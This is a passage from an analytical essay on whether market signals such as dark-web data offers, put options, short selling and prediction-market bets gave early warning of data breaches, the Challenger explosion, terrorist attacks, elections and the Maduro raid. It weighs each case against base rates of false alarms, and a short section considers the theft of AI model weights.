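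If every shadow breach was a false alarm, the rule had a recall of 38% and a precision of about 25%. But some of them were probably real breaches that the companies never noticed or never announced. Share prices fell by an average of 3.5% relative to the market in the five weeks after a shadow breach began. For the 81 disclosed breaches, they fell by 5.3% after the unusual offers began and by 0.75%, which could be chance, after the disclosure. Companies whose annual reports mentioned monitoring for cyber threats also had a 42% predicted probability of disclosing, against 14% for the others. But some sellers advertise old or nonexistent data, so a burst of offers does not prove that a new breach occurred.

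An outsider could not have used the rule as the researchers did at the time. They date each alarm to the first unusual week, but nobody could know that the test was met until at least the third. The company's average also seems to include later weeks. Even so, a lead of about six months would remain.

Outsiders can thus learn of a breach when the thief starts selling the stolen data, months before disclosure and perhaps before the victim finds out. These offers are a better warning than the share price. An average fall of 5% over five weeks is hard to notice in a single share, since the share in the earlier takeover example would stray from the market by about 12.5% in that time anyway. If an offer on an open forum names the company, it is arguably the first public report, so a price that falls afterwards gives no lead time.

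### Equifax, 2017

Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, lost the personal data of more than 140 million people. The SEC (2018) complaint against Jun Ying, the chief information officer of one of its business units, gives an unusually exact timeline:

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July | Security staff notice suspicious traffic and block it |
| 2 August | Equifax hires a law firm and outside investigators |
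| 25 August (Friday) | Ying works out that Equifax is probably the victim |
| 28 August (Monday) | Ying sells 6,815 shares |
| 7 September, after the close | Equifax announces the breach |
| 8 September | The share closes at $123.23, down from $142.72 |

Equifax had banned trading by the staff who knew about the breach, but Ying was not one of them. It had asked other employees to prepare help for the affected consumers, telling them the project was for an unnamed client. Ying noticed that the request was strangely urgent and texted a colleague, "We may be the one breached." On Monday morning he looked up how a 2015 breach had affected the share price of Experian, a competitor. Within an hour he had exercised all his stock options and sold the shares for more than $950,000, avoiding a loss of more than $117,000. He later pleaded guilty to insider trading, according to the Department of Justice.

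The public learned of the breach 40 days after its discovery and ten days after Ying's sale. Someone watching the share price during those ten days would have seen nothing alarming. The price rose from about $140, as implied by Ying's proceeds, to a close of $142.72 on 7 September. Ying's sale of 6,815 shares was also small, equal to 1.3% of the roughly 518,000 shares traded on 7 September.

Ying's trade would not have helped someone watching the options market either. Employee stock options come from the company and do not count toward put option volume or open interest. Other people may have bought puts, but an outsider would have had to distinguish their purchases from ordinary trading.

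### A pattern across many companies and a warning about one

A rough calculation shows how hard that is. Assume that 4,000 listed US companies have traded options, and that open interest in a company's puts typically differs from that of similar companies by a factor of 2.7 in either direction (one standard deviation of its logarithm). The 145 breaches in Mitts and Talley's sample occurred over six years, or about four every two months. Suppose that open interest in puts at those four companies is double what it would otherwise be, which is close to the largest effect they found.

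| Alarm if open interest in puts is | Breaches with an alarm (of 4) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 2 | about 975 |
| 8 times normal | 0.3 | about 75 |

At the lower level, about one alarm in 500 is correct. If breaches were ten times as common as Mitts and Talley's list suggests, about one in 50 would be correct.

The average of fifty breached companies varies by chance about one-seventh as much as a single company does, so a doubling is statistically significant in the average. At one company, though, it is smaller than the usual difference between similar companies. Comparing each company with its own past would remove some of the noise, but the effect Mitts and Talley measured that way was also smaller.

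Combining signals would work better. An analyst could check the companies that trigger the options alarm for unusual executive stock sales and dark-web offers, which might produce a short list worth investigating. None of these studies tested this combination, and most of its value would probably come from the dark-web offers.

### Theft of model weights

The theft of an AI model's weights begins like any other breach, and employees who haven't been told may guess what happened from urgent requests and canceled trips, as Ying did. After that, weight theft differs from other breaches in several ways.

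Breaches of personal data become public largely because state laws require companies to report them, but model weights are not customers' personal data. The SEC rule covers only listed companies and only material incidents. Newer laws may require AI laboratories to report some incidents to governments, but a private company that loses only its weights may have no duty to tell the public.

A private company also has no traded shares or put options. If the laboratory is listed, it is unclear how far its shares would fall after a theft. It would still have its model and could go on selling access to it, so investors would have to guess how much a competitor could gain from the copy. Even the breaches that Lin and his co-authors studied lowered prices by only 1.44% on average. If traders expect a smaller fall than that, they have little reason to buy puts, however good their information is.

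Dark-web offers of stolen weights would probably be rarer too. Thieves have to sell stolen passwords quickly, before the victims change them, but stolen weights stay useful for as long as the model is competitive. A government or rival laboratory could also use them privately without advertising them.

That leaves event contracts, which do not depend on a share price. But in the invented example at the start, Yes pays only if the theft becomes public by 30 June. An engineer who knows about the theft and knows that the laboratory plans to keep it secret would expect Yes to lose and would buy No, which pushes the price of Yes down. This trade would earn little with Yes at $0.05 but much more with Yes at $0.30, and outsiders would then see the price fall just after the weights were stolen.

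## Sudden disasters and attacks: Challenger, 11 September and 7 October

A data theft can stay hidden from the public for months, but an explosion or a large attack becomes public within minutes. Price moves can therefore give warning of such an event only if they come before it, which requires somebody to know or suspect something in advance.

### The Challenger explosion

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, shortly after launch. Its four main contractors were all listed companies. Rockwell made the shuttle and its engines, Lockheed ran ground support, Martin Marietta made the external fuel tank, and Morton Thiokol made the solid-fuel booster rockets. In *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, Maloney and Mulherin (2003) went through that day's trades in all four shares.

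The news crossed the Dow Jones wire at 11:47. A minute later somebody sold 3,200 Thiokol shares at a slightly lower price, the first trade that looks like a reaction. By 11:52 sell orders had overwhelmed the market in Thiokol, and the New York Stock Exchange halted trading in it. The other three kept trading. The table shows how far each share had moved since 11:30, before the launch:

| Time | Thiokol | Lockheed | Martin Marietta | Rockwell |
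|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | halted | −5.8% | −3.2% | −5.8% |
| 12:36 | −6.0% | −4.8% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| 13:00 | −7.7% | −4.8% | −6.7% | −4.3% |
| Whole day, from the previous close | −11.9% | −2.1% | −3.3% | −2.5% |

Thiokol's boosters had caused the disaster, and Maloney and Mulherin conclude that traders had apparently worked this out within an hour. The closing prices support this conclusion better than the early ones. At 1 p.m. Thiokol was only one percentage point below Martin Marietta, and the trading halt is the best evidence that traders had already singled it out. By the close, Thiokol had fallen by more than six times its usual daily movement, while the others had fallen by less than twice theirs.

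The blog Information Transfer Economics (2016) argues from simulations that a single shock shared by all four companies could explain the prices. That is plausible for the first hour but less so for the closing prices. Thiokol did get a larger share of its sales from NASA than the others, 18% against 9% to 12%, but Maloney and Mulherin estimate that this would explain a fall of only about 4.5%.

On 11 February the physicist Richard Feynman showed publicly that the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters, lose their springiness in the cold. A presidential commission confirmed the cause in June. The market was four months ahead of the commission but only a day or two ahead of the newspapers. The *New York Times* was already asking about the boosters on 30 January, and by 3 February the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that NASA was narrowing the cause to one of them.

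Few people could have profited from these price moves. Those who sold Thiokol between the explosion and the halt avoided a combined loss of about $114,000. Someone who bought the other three shares as they fell would have made 0.5% by the close, on a day when the Dow Jones index rose 1.1%.

All of this concerns the cause of the explosion. Trading gave no warning before the launch. Maloney and Mulherin found no short sales (sales of borrowed shares, which pay off if the price falls) of Thiokol that morning, and the price had risen slightly since the open. They also found nothing unusual in Thiokol's price, volume or short selling around earlier launches. A database of trades reported by company insiders showed none at Thiokol on the day of the explosion, but engineers and junior managers did not have to report their trades.

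### Why the engineers' fears did not reach the price

NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982, and one of its analysts warned in July 1985 that they had caused problems on earlier flights, especially cold ones. That autumn Thiokol asked a meeting of automotive engineers for help with the seals. Less than a day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended postponing it because of the cold.

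None of this moved the share price, partly because the engineers feared a disaster but did not know that one would happen. Suppose an engineer put the chance at 10%. Thiokol's shares fell by 12%, so selling them short would have gained 1.2% on average, less than the 1.9% the share typically moved in a day. If NASA had taken the engineers' advice, the trade would have earned nothing. The engineers also had at most one morning of trading in which to act, and people trying to stop a launch may not think of betting on its failure, or may find the idea repugnant.

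Outside investors do not seem to have made the connection either. Maloney and Mulherin searched the financial press for signs that analysts knew about the seals and found none. The day before the crash, one brokerage's analysts were warmly recommending Thiokol.

An event contract would have removed one of these obstacles, because it pays out on the disaster itself rather than its effect on a large company. Suppose a contract had paid $1 if that flight was lost, when the usual risk was 1% and the engineers' estimate was 10%. If the engineers had bought until the price matched their estimate, it would have risen from $0.01 to $0.10. If they judged the risk correctly, nine out of ten such tenfold rises would still be followed by a safe flight.

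Inside information could not have pushed the price to $0.90, because nobody had information that would justify that price. No insider knows the date of a true accident, so a price can at most reflect a raised risk, and the same holds for AI accidents. A raised risk can still be worth knowing about, because delaying a launch until the weather warms up does very little harm compared with losing a shuttle and its crew.

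### Put options before 11 September 2001

The planners of an attack know its date in advance, as commanders did before the military operations of 2026. Osama bin Laden said he learned on 5 September 2001 when the attacks would take place, which left four trading days before they happened.

On 6 September investors traded 25 put options on United Airlines' parent company for every call option. On 10 September they traded six puts for every call on American Airlines' parent. When the exchanges reopened on 17 September, United's parent fell by 43% and American's by 40%. Several professors and options traders told reporters that somebody must have known about the attacks in advance.

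Poteshman (2006), in *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001*, asked how unusual this trading was. He calculated three measures for options on the 1,000 largest US companies on every trading day from 1990 to early September 2001. He then took the highest value that either airline reached in the four days before the attacks and ranked it against this history:

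| Measure | Rank among single days | Rank among four-day highs |
|---|---|---|
| Puts traded for each call | higher than 97% | higher than 89% |
| Bets on a fall compared with bets on a rise | higher than 80% | higher than 49% |
| Net buying of puts compared with the company's own past | higher than 99% | higher than 96% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because commentators had picked out the most extreme of the four days. Poteshman gives most weight to the third measure, because buying puts is the simplest way to profit from a fall. He concludes that put buying was unusually high, which is consistent with trading on advance knowledge.

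But a rank of 96% means that 4% of ordinary four-day periods are at least as extreme. A year has about 63 such periods, so a typical large company has two or three this extreme each year. With two airlines, the chance that at least one would rank this high in an ordinary period is about 8%, and Poteshman acknowledges that he did not adjust for this.

He also notes that on 7 November investors traded 7.74 puts for each call on American, more than on 10 September. Three trading days later, an American Airlines plane crashed in New York. Investigators all but ruled out terrorism, so it is hard to see how anyone could have traded on the crash in advance.

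The staff of the 9/11 Commission, the US government's inquiry into the attacks, could go further than a statistical study because the SEC and the FBI had identified the buyers. One US investment adviser, with $5.3 billion under management, had bought 95% of the United puts on 6 September. It expected airlines to do badly, partly because new punctuality figures suggested they were carrying fewer passengers. On 10 September it also bought 115,000 shares in American, and these fell sharply a week later.

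The SEC traced much of the buying of American Airlines puts on 10 September to an investment newsletter that had recommended them the day before. It interviewed 28 of the buyers, and 26 gave the newsletter as their reason. Another 27 buyers were subscribers. A New York hedge fund that had bought more than a third of the United puts traded on 7 September also owned United shares, and lost $85,000 overall when trading resumed.

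These explanations rest partly on what traders said about their motives. The subscriber list and the losing positions are stronger evidence, because someone who knew about the attacks would not have bought airline shares the day before. Poteshman's finding and the Commission's are therefore compatible. Put buying was unusually heavy, and much of it came from a newsletter's subscribers.

An outsider watching at the time would have had little basis for interpreting the orders. According to a *Barron's* article that Poteshman cites, dealers did not raise their asking prices when the orders arrived, so they apparently suspected nothing. Investigators needed the buyers' names, more than 40 SEC staff and a review of 9.5 million transactions to explain the trades.

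### Short selling before 7 October 2023

Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In *Trading on Terror?*, Jackson and Mitts (2023) reported a burst of short selling on 2 October in a New York-listed fund that tracks Israeli shares.

Two trades that afternoon, of 50,733 and 174,869 shares, appear to account for the burst. The daily average in September was 1,581 shares, according to The Economist's *Who made millions trading the October 7th attacks?* The fund fell 7% on the Monday after the attack and had fallen 17% by 27 October.

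A dealer who has agreed to buy a large block of shares from a client may sell them first and receive them afterwards, and the records count this as short selling even though the dealer isn't betting that the price will fall. Jackson and Mitts infer that existing shareholders were selling a block, because the number of borrowed shares jumped and then dropped sharply a day later. If so, about $12 million of Israeli shares were sold this way. Jackson and Mitts regard this as equally consistent with advance knowledge, but investors also sell simply to reduce their holdings.

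The paper's best argument is that short selling in the fund also peaked on 3 April, two days before Hamas had first planned to attack, according to Israeli press reports. Two large peaks in one year would be unlikely to both fall just before a planned attack by chance.

However, 3 April and 2 October were also the first trading days of a quarter, when many funds adjust their holdings. A short seller quoted in Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War* pointed out that several funds tracking other countries had nearly identical levels of short selling around 2 October. But Jackson and Mitts found no comparable peak in September and October of the previous five years, so the start of a quarter does not regularly produce one.

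They also studied options on Israeli companies traded in New York. The number of outstanding contracts expiring on 13 October grew faster than the number expiring later. A similar test on contracts expiring on 22 September found no such difference. The data did not show whether the buyers were betting on a rise or a fall.

The study's findings about Tel Aviv held up less well. Its first version put the profit from new short positions in Bank Leumi at 3.2 billion shekels. The correct figure was about 32 million, because Tel Aviv share prices are in agorot, or hundredths of a shekel. Yaniv Pagot, the exchange's head of trading, told the business newspaper Globes that short sellers must sign a lending agreement with a member of the exchange, which makes them visible to the regulator. He told Reuters that an Israeli bank known to the exchange had taken the Leumi position.

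Globes checked the data and found that short positions in Leumi had grown from 285 million shekels in late July to 422 million on 5 October. Most of the growth had come by the last week of September.

Jackson and Mitts corrected the error, and Mitts replied that it did not affect the findings on the fund and the options. The Israel Securities Authority examined trading right after the attack and again when it learned of the study. Globes reported on 6 December that the authority had found nothing suspicious. The authority also said that average short positions had fallen before the attack, whereas Jackson and Mitts had found a rise.

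The authority supervises only trading in Israel, so it did not review the New York fund (Egan, *Israeli regulator says no suspicious trading before October 7*, CNN). The SEC and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, would not tell CNN whether they were investigating. The Israeli finding therefore greatly weakens the Tel Aviv evidence but hardly affects the evidence from New York.

### How often ordinary days look suspicious

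Short selling in the Israeli fund on 2 October ranked 30th among 3,570 trading days since 2009. Jackson and Mitts consider this extremely unlikely to be chance, but short selling was at least that high on about two days a year. Any given week has about a 4% chance of including such a day, the same as the chance of a four-day period with as much put buying as American Airlines had before 11 September.

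A 4% chance is small if somebody chose the test beforehand, but people choose what to look at after a disaster, when they already know what happened. They can examine airlines, insurers, banks or whole-market funds, count puts or short sales, and go back a day or a month. If each of 20 unrelated searches has a 4% chance of finding something striking, there is a 56% chance that at least one will. The SEC examined 103 companies after 11 September, and about four should by chance have shown put buying as unusual as American's. Shares in related companies move together, so in practice there would be many such patterns before some events and none before others.

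As an invented example, suppose plotters trade ahead of 10 attacks in every 1,000, and their trades always leave a visible pattern. If investigators choose one test beforehand, they will find the pattern in those 10 cases and, by chance, in about 40 of the other 990, so one in five of their apparent discoveries is real. If they run 20 tests and report the most striking result, they will find something in about 554 of the 990, and fewer than one in fifty of their apparent discoveries is real.

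Investigators can still tell real cases of informed trading from the others if they can find out who traded. Someone watching prices before an attack does not know who is trading or that an attack is coming. Treating each day that resembled 2 October as an alarm would have produced about 30 alarms in 14 years. Jackson and Mitts found no relationship between changes in the fund's short selling and its return over the following week.

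## Elections, private polls and the date of a vote

Usually only the plotters know that an attack is coming. Many more people have some advance knowledge of political events, and they can bet on the events themselves instead of looking for a share price that depends on them.

Informed traders have different kinds of information. A campaign or a rich trader may have a better estimate than the public of a result that nobody knows yet. Someone at a newspaper or polling company may see a poll before it is published. A prime minister's staff may know of a decision the prime minister has already made. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* rates the risk of insider trading highest for decisions by groups, such as military operations, because many people help to prepare them, and lowest for outcomes that the public decides, such as elections.

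### The trader who commissioned his own polls

By 18 October 2024, 18 days before the US presidential election, four Polymarket accounts had bet about $30 million that Donald Trump would win, according to Hot Air's *Too Weird to Check* (2024). All four had received their money through the same cryptocurrency exchange, which suggested a single owner. Trump's price had risen from about $0.50 at the start of the month to about $0.60. It is hard to say how much of the rise the four accounts caused, because other people were trading on campaign news at the same time.

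Many people took the bets for manipulation. The polls were close, and critics suspected that a Trump supporter was trying to make a Trump victory look more likely than it was, according to the business-school magazine IESE Insight. ABC News' *The big bet on the UK election* describes campaigns that have bet heavily on their own candidate to attract attention, which works best in small markets. Manipulation would also have cost less than the size of the bets suggests. If Trump's true chance was 50% and the buyer paid an average of $0.55 a share, the expected loss on $30 million was only about $2.7 million.

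The owner was a French trader who called himself Théo. "My intent is just making money," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Fortune*. Trump had done better in the swing states in 2020 than the polls predicted, and Théo thought that pollsters were again missing Trump voters, who either hid their preference or refused to take part. His solution was to ask people whom they expected their neighbors to vote for. A person who won't admit to supporting Trump may still say that the neighbors do, and each answer gives some information about several voters.

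Théo paid the polling company YouGov to ask this question, without telling it about his bets. According to an article republished by the investment newsletter Grey Swan Fraternity, he had already staked the $30 million before he hired YouGov. After he received the results at the end of October, he raised his stake to about $80 million, spread over 11 accounts. The day after Trump won, Lake (2024), in *A mystery Polymarket trader bet major money that Trump would win*, put the winnings at $40 million. IESE Insight gives $85 million. Lake's figure is probably lower because reporters had not yet linked all the accounts.

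The price rise that people argued about in mid-October therefore came before Théo had any private results. It reflected his reading of public polls. His private poll could have affected the price only in the last week or so before the vote.

Even a good private poll leaves a lot of doubt. Suppose public polls show two candidates tied, with a typical error of 3 points, so each has a 50% chance of winning. After seeing a private survey, a trader estimates that one of them leads by 2 points, with a typical error of 2.5. That candidate's chance is now 79%, so the trader will lose about one such bet in five.

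Observers in October knew more about this buyer than they usually would, because anyone could add up the four accounts' bets on the blockchain. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, was praising the site's transparency at the time (Fortune, 2024). But the blockchain doesn't record why someone buys. A buyer who spreads purchases over several accounts is probably trying to get a good price, whereas a manipulator would want the price to jump. Trump's victory doesn't settle whether Théo was well informed, since it was only 1.2 times as likely under a 60% forecast as under a 50% one.

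Campaign workers also have better estimates of the result than the public, because they see internal polls. Some told NPR (2026) that they had made thousands of dollars by betting on their own candidates. But they tend to believe in those candidates, so an outsider who saw their bets could not tell inside knowledge from enthusiasm.

### Private exit polls on Brexit night

On 23 June 2016 the UK voted on whether to leave the European Union. *The Brexit Short*, a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, found that at least a dozen hedge funds had bought private exit polls, surveys of people who have just voted. YouGov, Survation, ICM, BMG and ComRes all conducted them, and some pollsters sent clients new figures as often as every hour during voting. UK law forbids publishing exit polls before voting ends at 10 p.m., and the broadcasters had decided not to run their usual one, so the funds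 had information that the public lacked. Most of the investigation's sources were anonymous because the pollsters had signed confidentiality agreements.

Survation's private poll pointed to Leave, according to the Leave campaigner Nigel Farage and others who knew the results, while YouGov's pointed to Remain. YouGov sold its poll to one fund for roughly $1 million and gave Sky News a separate poll, released just after 10 p.m., that also pointed to Remain. The fund could therefore guess what Sky was about to report. YouGov's founder, Stephan Shakespeare, denies that this was the purpose and says the fund did not know what the Sky poll would show.

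Before the vote, The Independent's *EU referendum* had warned that large positions taken by well-informed hedge funds might shift the bookmakers' odds. If the funds did have any such effect, nobody could have noticed it, because prices first moved the wrong way:

| Time | News | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | Sky reports Farage expecting defeat, then YouGov's poll with Remain ahead | Betting odds imply about a 10% chance of Leave |
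| 10:52 p.m. | | The pound passes $1.50, a six-month high |
| Just after midnight | Newcastle votes Remain by much less than expected | The chance of Remain on the trading site IG falls from 91.5% to 69.5% |
| 12:16 a.m. | Sunderland votes 61.3% Leave, against about 53% expected | The pound hits $1.43 a minute later |
| 4:39 a.m. | The BBC projects a Leave victory | |
| 5:28 a.m. | | The pound reaches its low of $1.32 |

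Public information alone justified more doubt about a Remain win than the odds showed. YouGov had Remain at 51.6%, with a sampling error of 3 points. Taken at face value, that implies a 30% chance of a Leave win.

*The behaviour of betting and currency markets* (Auld and Linton, 2017) compared prices on the night of the 2016 EU referendum with a model that updated the chance of Leave after each local result. By 1:17 a.m. ten areas had reported, and the Leave vote was on average 3.2 points higher than expected. The same surprise across the whole country would have put Leave at 51.6%, close to its final 51.9%. In a later account, Auld concludes that both the betting and the currency markets took about three hours too long to absorb the results. Remain was still a strong favorite on the Betfair exchange after Newcastle and Sunderland had reported, according to PoliticalBetting's *Remember this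 from June 23/24 2016* (2018). The published study at first reported that gamblers were an hour ahead of currency traders, a claim repeated in *Gamblers predicted Brexit before financial traders, study finds* (2019), but Auld and Linton issued a correction in 2023.

Among the funds that bought exit polls, Rokos made more than $100 million in a day and Brevan Howard made $160 million. But Odey made about $300 million, and its founder says it bought no exit poll that day, so the profits don't show how much the polls helped.

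The funds' trades could stay hidden because the currency market is so large. Auld and Linton counted about $5.5 billion of trading in pound futures alone that night, compared with £51 million on Betfair. The funds also gained because betting against the pound was cheap while most traders expected Remain. Someone watching the pound at 11 p.m. would have concluded that Remain had won. The local results, which were free to read, gave the useful early warning.

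### An hour before a published poll

A poll can be worth trading on even if it turns out to be wrong, because its publication moves prices. Shortly before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, traders offered YouGov huge sums to see its next poll 30 to 60 minutes early, but YouGov refused, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's sources.

On 6 November 2026, three days after the US midterm elections, the *New York Times* reported that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged a trader's large, profitable bets on Polymarket and Kalshi as suspicious. The trader had placed them before the release of polls on the Senate races in Nebraska and Michigan, in one case about an hour before a poll by the *Times* and Siena. The polls favored the candidates the trader had backed.

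Two days later Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, reported that the trader had a long history of large, risky bets. One of the Michigan bets came while the pollsters were still interviewing voters, so no final result existed to leak. By matching blockchain deposits to trades on Kalshi, Abrams also found that the trader may have bet $153,000 on the Nebraska race ten minutes after its poll came out, which would make that bet a reaction to the news. Two experts who reviewed these findings saw no strong sign of foul play.

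The trader also kept the bets until Election Day, although someone who had only seen a poll early could have sold at a profit as soon as the price jumped. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the price after the poll was fair, holding was worth as much on average as selling, and a gambler who liked risk might well have held on.

Chance can easily produce such a coincidence. Suppose 30 polls on a race come out at separate times during the last 30 days, and half of them are good for the candidate a trader is backing. A bet placed at a random moment has about a 2% chance of falling within the hour before a good poll. A trader who places 50 bets has about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once.

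During the campaign, Kalshi had blocked politicians and campaign workers from betting on elections, and Polymarket had tightened its rules against trading on private information. A block on campaign workers does not cover the staff of a newspaper or pollster, who see a poll first. Even if the trader did see the poll, an outsider who copied the bet at once would have had an hour's notice of the poll but no advance notice of the election result.

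### Bets on the date of the UK election

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced just after 5 p.m. on 22 May 2024 that the country would vote on 4 July. Most commentators had expected an election between October and December. But Sunak's office and party headquarters had already done a lot of planning for 4 July, according to the Gambling Commission's *Two admit General Election betting offences* (2026).

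Craig Williams, an aide to Sunak, attended planning meetings in Downing Street. Three days before the announcement, he bet £100 on a July election at odds of 5 to 1, which imply a probability of about 17%. The radio station Gaydio reported that prosecutors said he also placed bets of £250 and £22.50. The Gambling Commission (2025) charged 15 people with cheating, and in June 2026 Williams and another defendant, Amy Hind, pleaded guilty.

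Odds on a July election had implied a probability of 8% to 16%, according to the academic website Election Analysis. The odds on the betting exchange Smarkets shortened sharply on the afternoon of 21 May, according to data in the BBC's *Election betting claims put focus on who knew what and when*. People bet several thousand pounds on Betfair that day. By midday on 22 May, the implied probability was 56%.

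By then the rumor was public. The financial news service MNI (2024) was discussing a snap election that morning, and SBC News' *Betfair swings to July as month of General Election* (2024) attributed the betting to rumors. So the 56% price, five hours before the announcement, was partly a reaction to public rumors. The previous afternoon's move is more valuable because it came about a day before the announcement and apparently before most of the published speculation.

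Williams's £100 bet looked like any other, but the market as a whole was easier to interpret. An unlikely date was suddenly becoming popular with no published news to explain it, and dozens of staff could have known the reason. In such a small market, a few thousand pounds could change the odds, whether or not the buyers knew anything.

Other bets on decisions already made have been harder to interpret. OPB's *A Polymarket trader made $300,000 betting on Biden's pardons* (2026) describes two accounts that always bet correctly on whom President Biden would pardon. Joshua Mitts, who has screened Polymarket for suspicious bets, points out that a trader can have information about pardons without being an insider. In October 2026 Kalshi examined a handful of small bets that had correctly named an unlikely candidate as the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing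 long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). Several bets that small might leave no visible signal in a contract's price record.

### The lead times compared

| Case | From bet to news | From readable price move to news | Could an observer tell an informed bet from a guess? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Théo, 2024 | more than 18 days | 18 days, at a price of only $0.60 | No, and many suspected manipulation |
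| Brexit night, 2016 | probably some hours | none, as prices first moved the wrong way | No |
| Senate polls, 2026 | about an hour, to the poll | none established | No, and it remains disputed |
| UK election date, 2024 | three days | about a day, or five hours at 56% | Not from one bet, but probably from the surge |

The longest lead time came with the weakest signal, a rise from 50% to 60%, which multiplied the odds by 1.5. In the UK election case, the probability rose from about 12% to 56%, which multiplied the odds by more than nine but gave at most a day's warning.

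It is also unclear how often such surges mislead. People in Westminster had spent part of the winter talking about an election in May 2024, until Sunak ruled it out in March. None of these accounts includes a count of how often the odds on other dates moved on rumors that came to nothing.

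## Bets before the Maduro raid and the strike on Iran

Dozens of people knew the date of the British election early, and even more know about a military operation in advance. Polymarket lets them bet on it under a pseudonym. Suspicious bets came before the US captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and before the US and Israel struck Iran on 28 February. The Maduro bets led to criminal charges, and the court papers date most of the trades closely.

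### A soldier's purchases

The CFTC regulates event contracts in the US. Its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, helped to plan and carry out the raid. He signed a secrecy agreement on 8 December 2025. On 24 December he applied to a regulated US exchange but could not open an account, despite contacting customer support on three days. On 26 December he opened a Polymarket account. According to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026), he reached the offshore site through a virtual private network, which can hide a user's location.

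Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026. ABC News calls the case the first insider trading trial involving a prediction market (*Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*, 2026). Van Dyke's lawyers plan to argue that such bets by soldiers were not widely regarded as illegal or improper.

Nearly all the money went into a contract that paid $1 if Maduro lost power by 31 January. The complaint gives these times, in US Eastern Time:

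| Time | What happened | Price of Yes | Time before the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December, evening | Van Dyke buys 14,600 shares | below $0.13 | more than 3 days |
| 1 January, evening | He buys 73,700 | below $0.13 | more than a day |
| 2 January, morning | He buys 90,300 | below $0.13 | less than a day |
| 2 January, 8:30–10:00 p.m. | He buys more than 250,000 | below $0.13 | 6 to 8 hours |
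| 2 January, 10:42 p.m. | The price jumps for a moment | about $0.22 | 5 hours 39 minutes |
| 3 January, 1:15 a.m. | The price is still low | below $0.13 | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 3 January, 4:21 a.m. | President Trump announces the capture | $0.375 | none |
| 3 January, 4:25 a.m. | Traders have read the news | $0.955 | |
| 3 January, 7:14 a.m. | The contract resolves | $1.00 | |

Van Dyke paid an average of $0.074 a share. The complaint does not give the price of each purchase, but none of them raised the price for long. It drifted down in late December and early January, while he was buying. Someone watching only the price would have thought Maduro's removal by the end of January was becoming less likely. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) puts total trading in eleven Polymarket contracts connected with the operation at about $89 million. Van Dyke's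 stakes were only about 0.04% of that.

The first lasting price rise, from below $0.13 to $0.375, came between 1:15 and 4:21 a.m. The raid was probably under way by then, so the buyers may have been reacting to reports of aircraft or explosions in Caracas. An alarm set at $0.25 would have gone off at most three hours before Trump's post, and perhaps only after the first helicopters had arrived.

### The size of the profit

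The CFTC puts Van Dyke's profit at more than $404,000 on the Maduro contract and more than $5,000 on three others, which covered whether, by 31 January, US forces would be in Venezuela, the United States would invade, and Trump would invoke war powers. The total is consistent with the $409,881 on 13 bets reported in the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. Press reports such as Fortune (2026) round it to "more than $400,000".

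Mitts and Ofir put the profit of the same account, which traded as "Burdensome-Mix", higher, at roughly $485,000 on a stake of $38,500. They may have counted something that the charges leave out, but the returned stake doesn't explain the gap, because the charged profit and stake together come to only about $444,000. That is very close to the $444,209 that Van Dyke received when he converted his winnings to dollars on 15 January. Gómez-Cram and colleagues calculated the profit independently, and Nechepurenko reports that their figure matches the indictment to the dollar. The charged figure is therefore the better one. The stake is less certain. The Justice Department gives $33,034 and ABC News, citing the indictment, gives $33,934, which looks like a typing error in one of them.

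Even an insider can misjudge a contract. One of Van Dyke's smaller bets was that the US would invade. The contract resolved to No despite the raid, and he made money on it only because he had sold his Yes shares on 3 January.

### Six new wallets before the strike on Iran

Much less is known about the traders who bet on Iran. Mitts and Ofir report that six newly created wallets earned about $1.2 million from the contract "US strikes Iran by February 28?", after buying Yes shares for as little as $0.10 in the hours before the attack. An account called "Magamyman" made about $553,000 of this. It first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when Yes shares cost $0.17, so an outsider who spotted the trade would have had at most 71 minutes' warning. Mitts and Ofir do not give a clock time for the trade or the news. If the account bought all its shares at about $0.17, it paid roughly $113,000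 for 666,000 shares.

The price was already high for a contract with about a day left. A 17% chance of a strike each day would mean a 73% chance of one within a week. Many traders evidently expected an attack soon, so some of the six may have been well-informed gamblers who got the day right. It is still suspicious that six new wallets made the same bet within hours. Mitts and Ofir think the information came from military or national security personnel, or possibly from foreign nationals. In a separate case, Israeli authorities have indicted a civilian and an army reservist for allegedly using classified wartime information to bet on Polymarket.

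### A score for every bet

Three groups of researchers have searched Polymarket's records for more traders like these. Mitts and Ofir's screen covers nearly 50,000 wallets from February 2024 to February 2026. It scores each pairing of a wallet with a market, because an insider may know about only one event. It flagged 210,718 pairs, which won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in what they call anomalous profit. The win rate was more than 60 standard deviations above what chance would produce, which they estimated by randomly shuffling the data.

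In a sample this large, a gap of less than seven percentage points can amount to 60 standard deviations. Profit is also one of the five signs in the score, so the screen somewhat favors winners, whatever they knew. The average flagged pair made only about $680, which suggests that few pairs resemble the Maduro trades.

Mitts and Ofir regard the $143 million as a lower bound, because the screen ignores sales and positions under $500 and cannot catch insiders who deliberately keep their bets small. But any flagged pairs that reflect luck rather than inside information inflate the estimate. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that a suspicious bet may be a hedge against another position and some of the patterns may be coincidence.

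### Skill, luck and accounts that bet once

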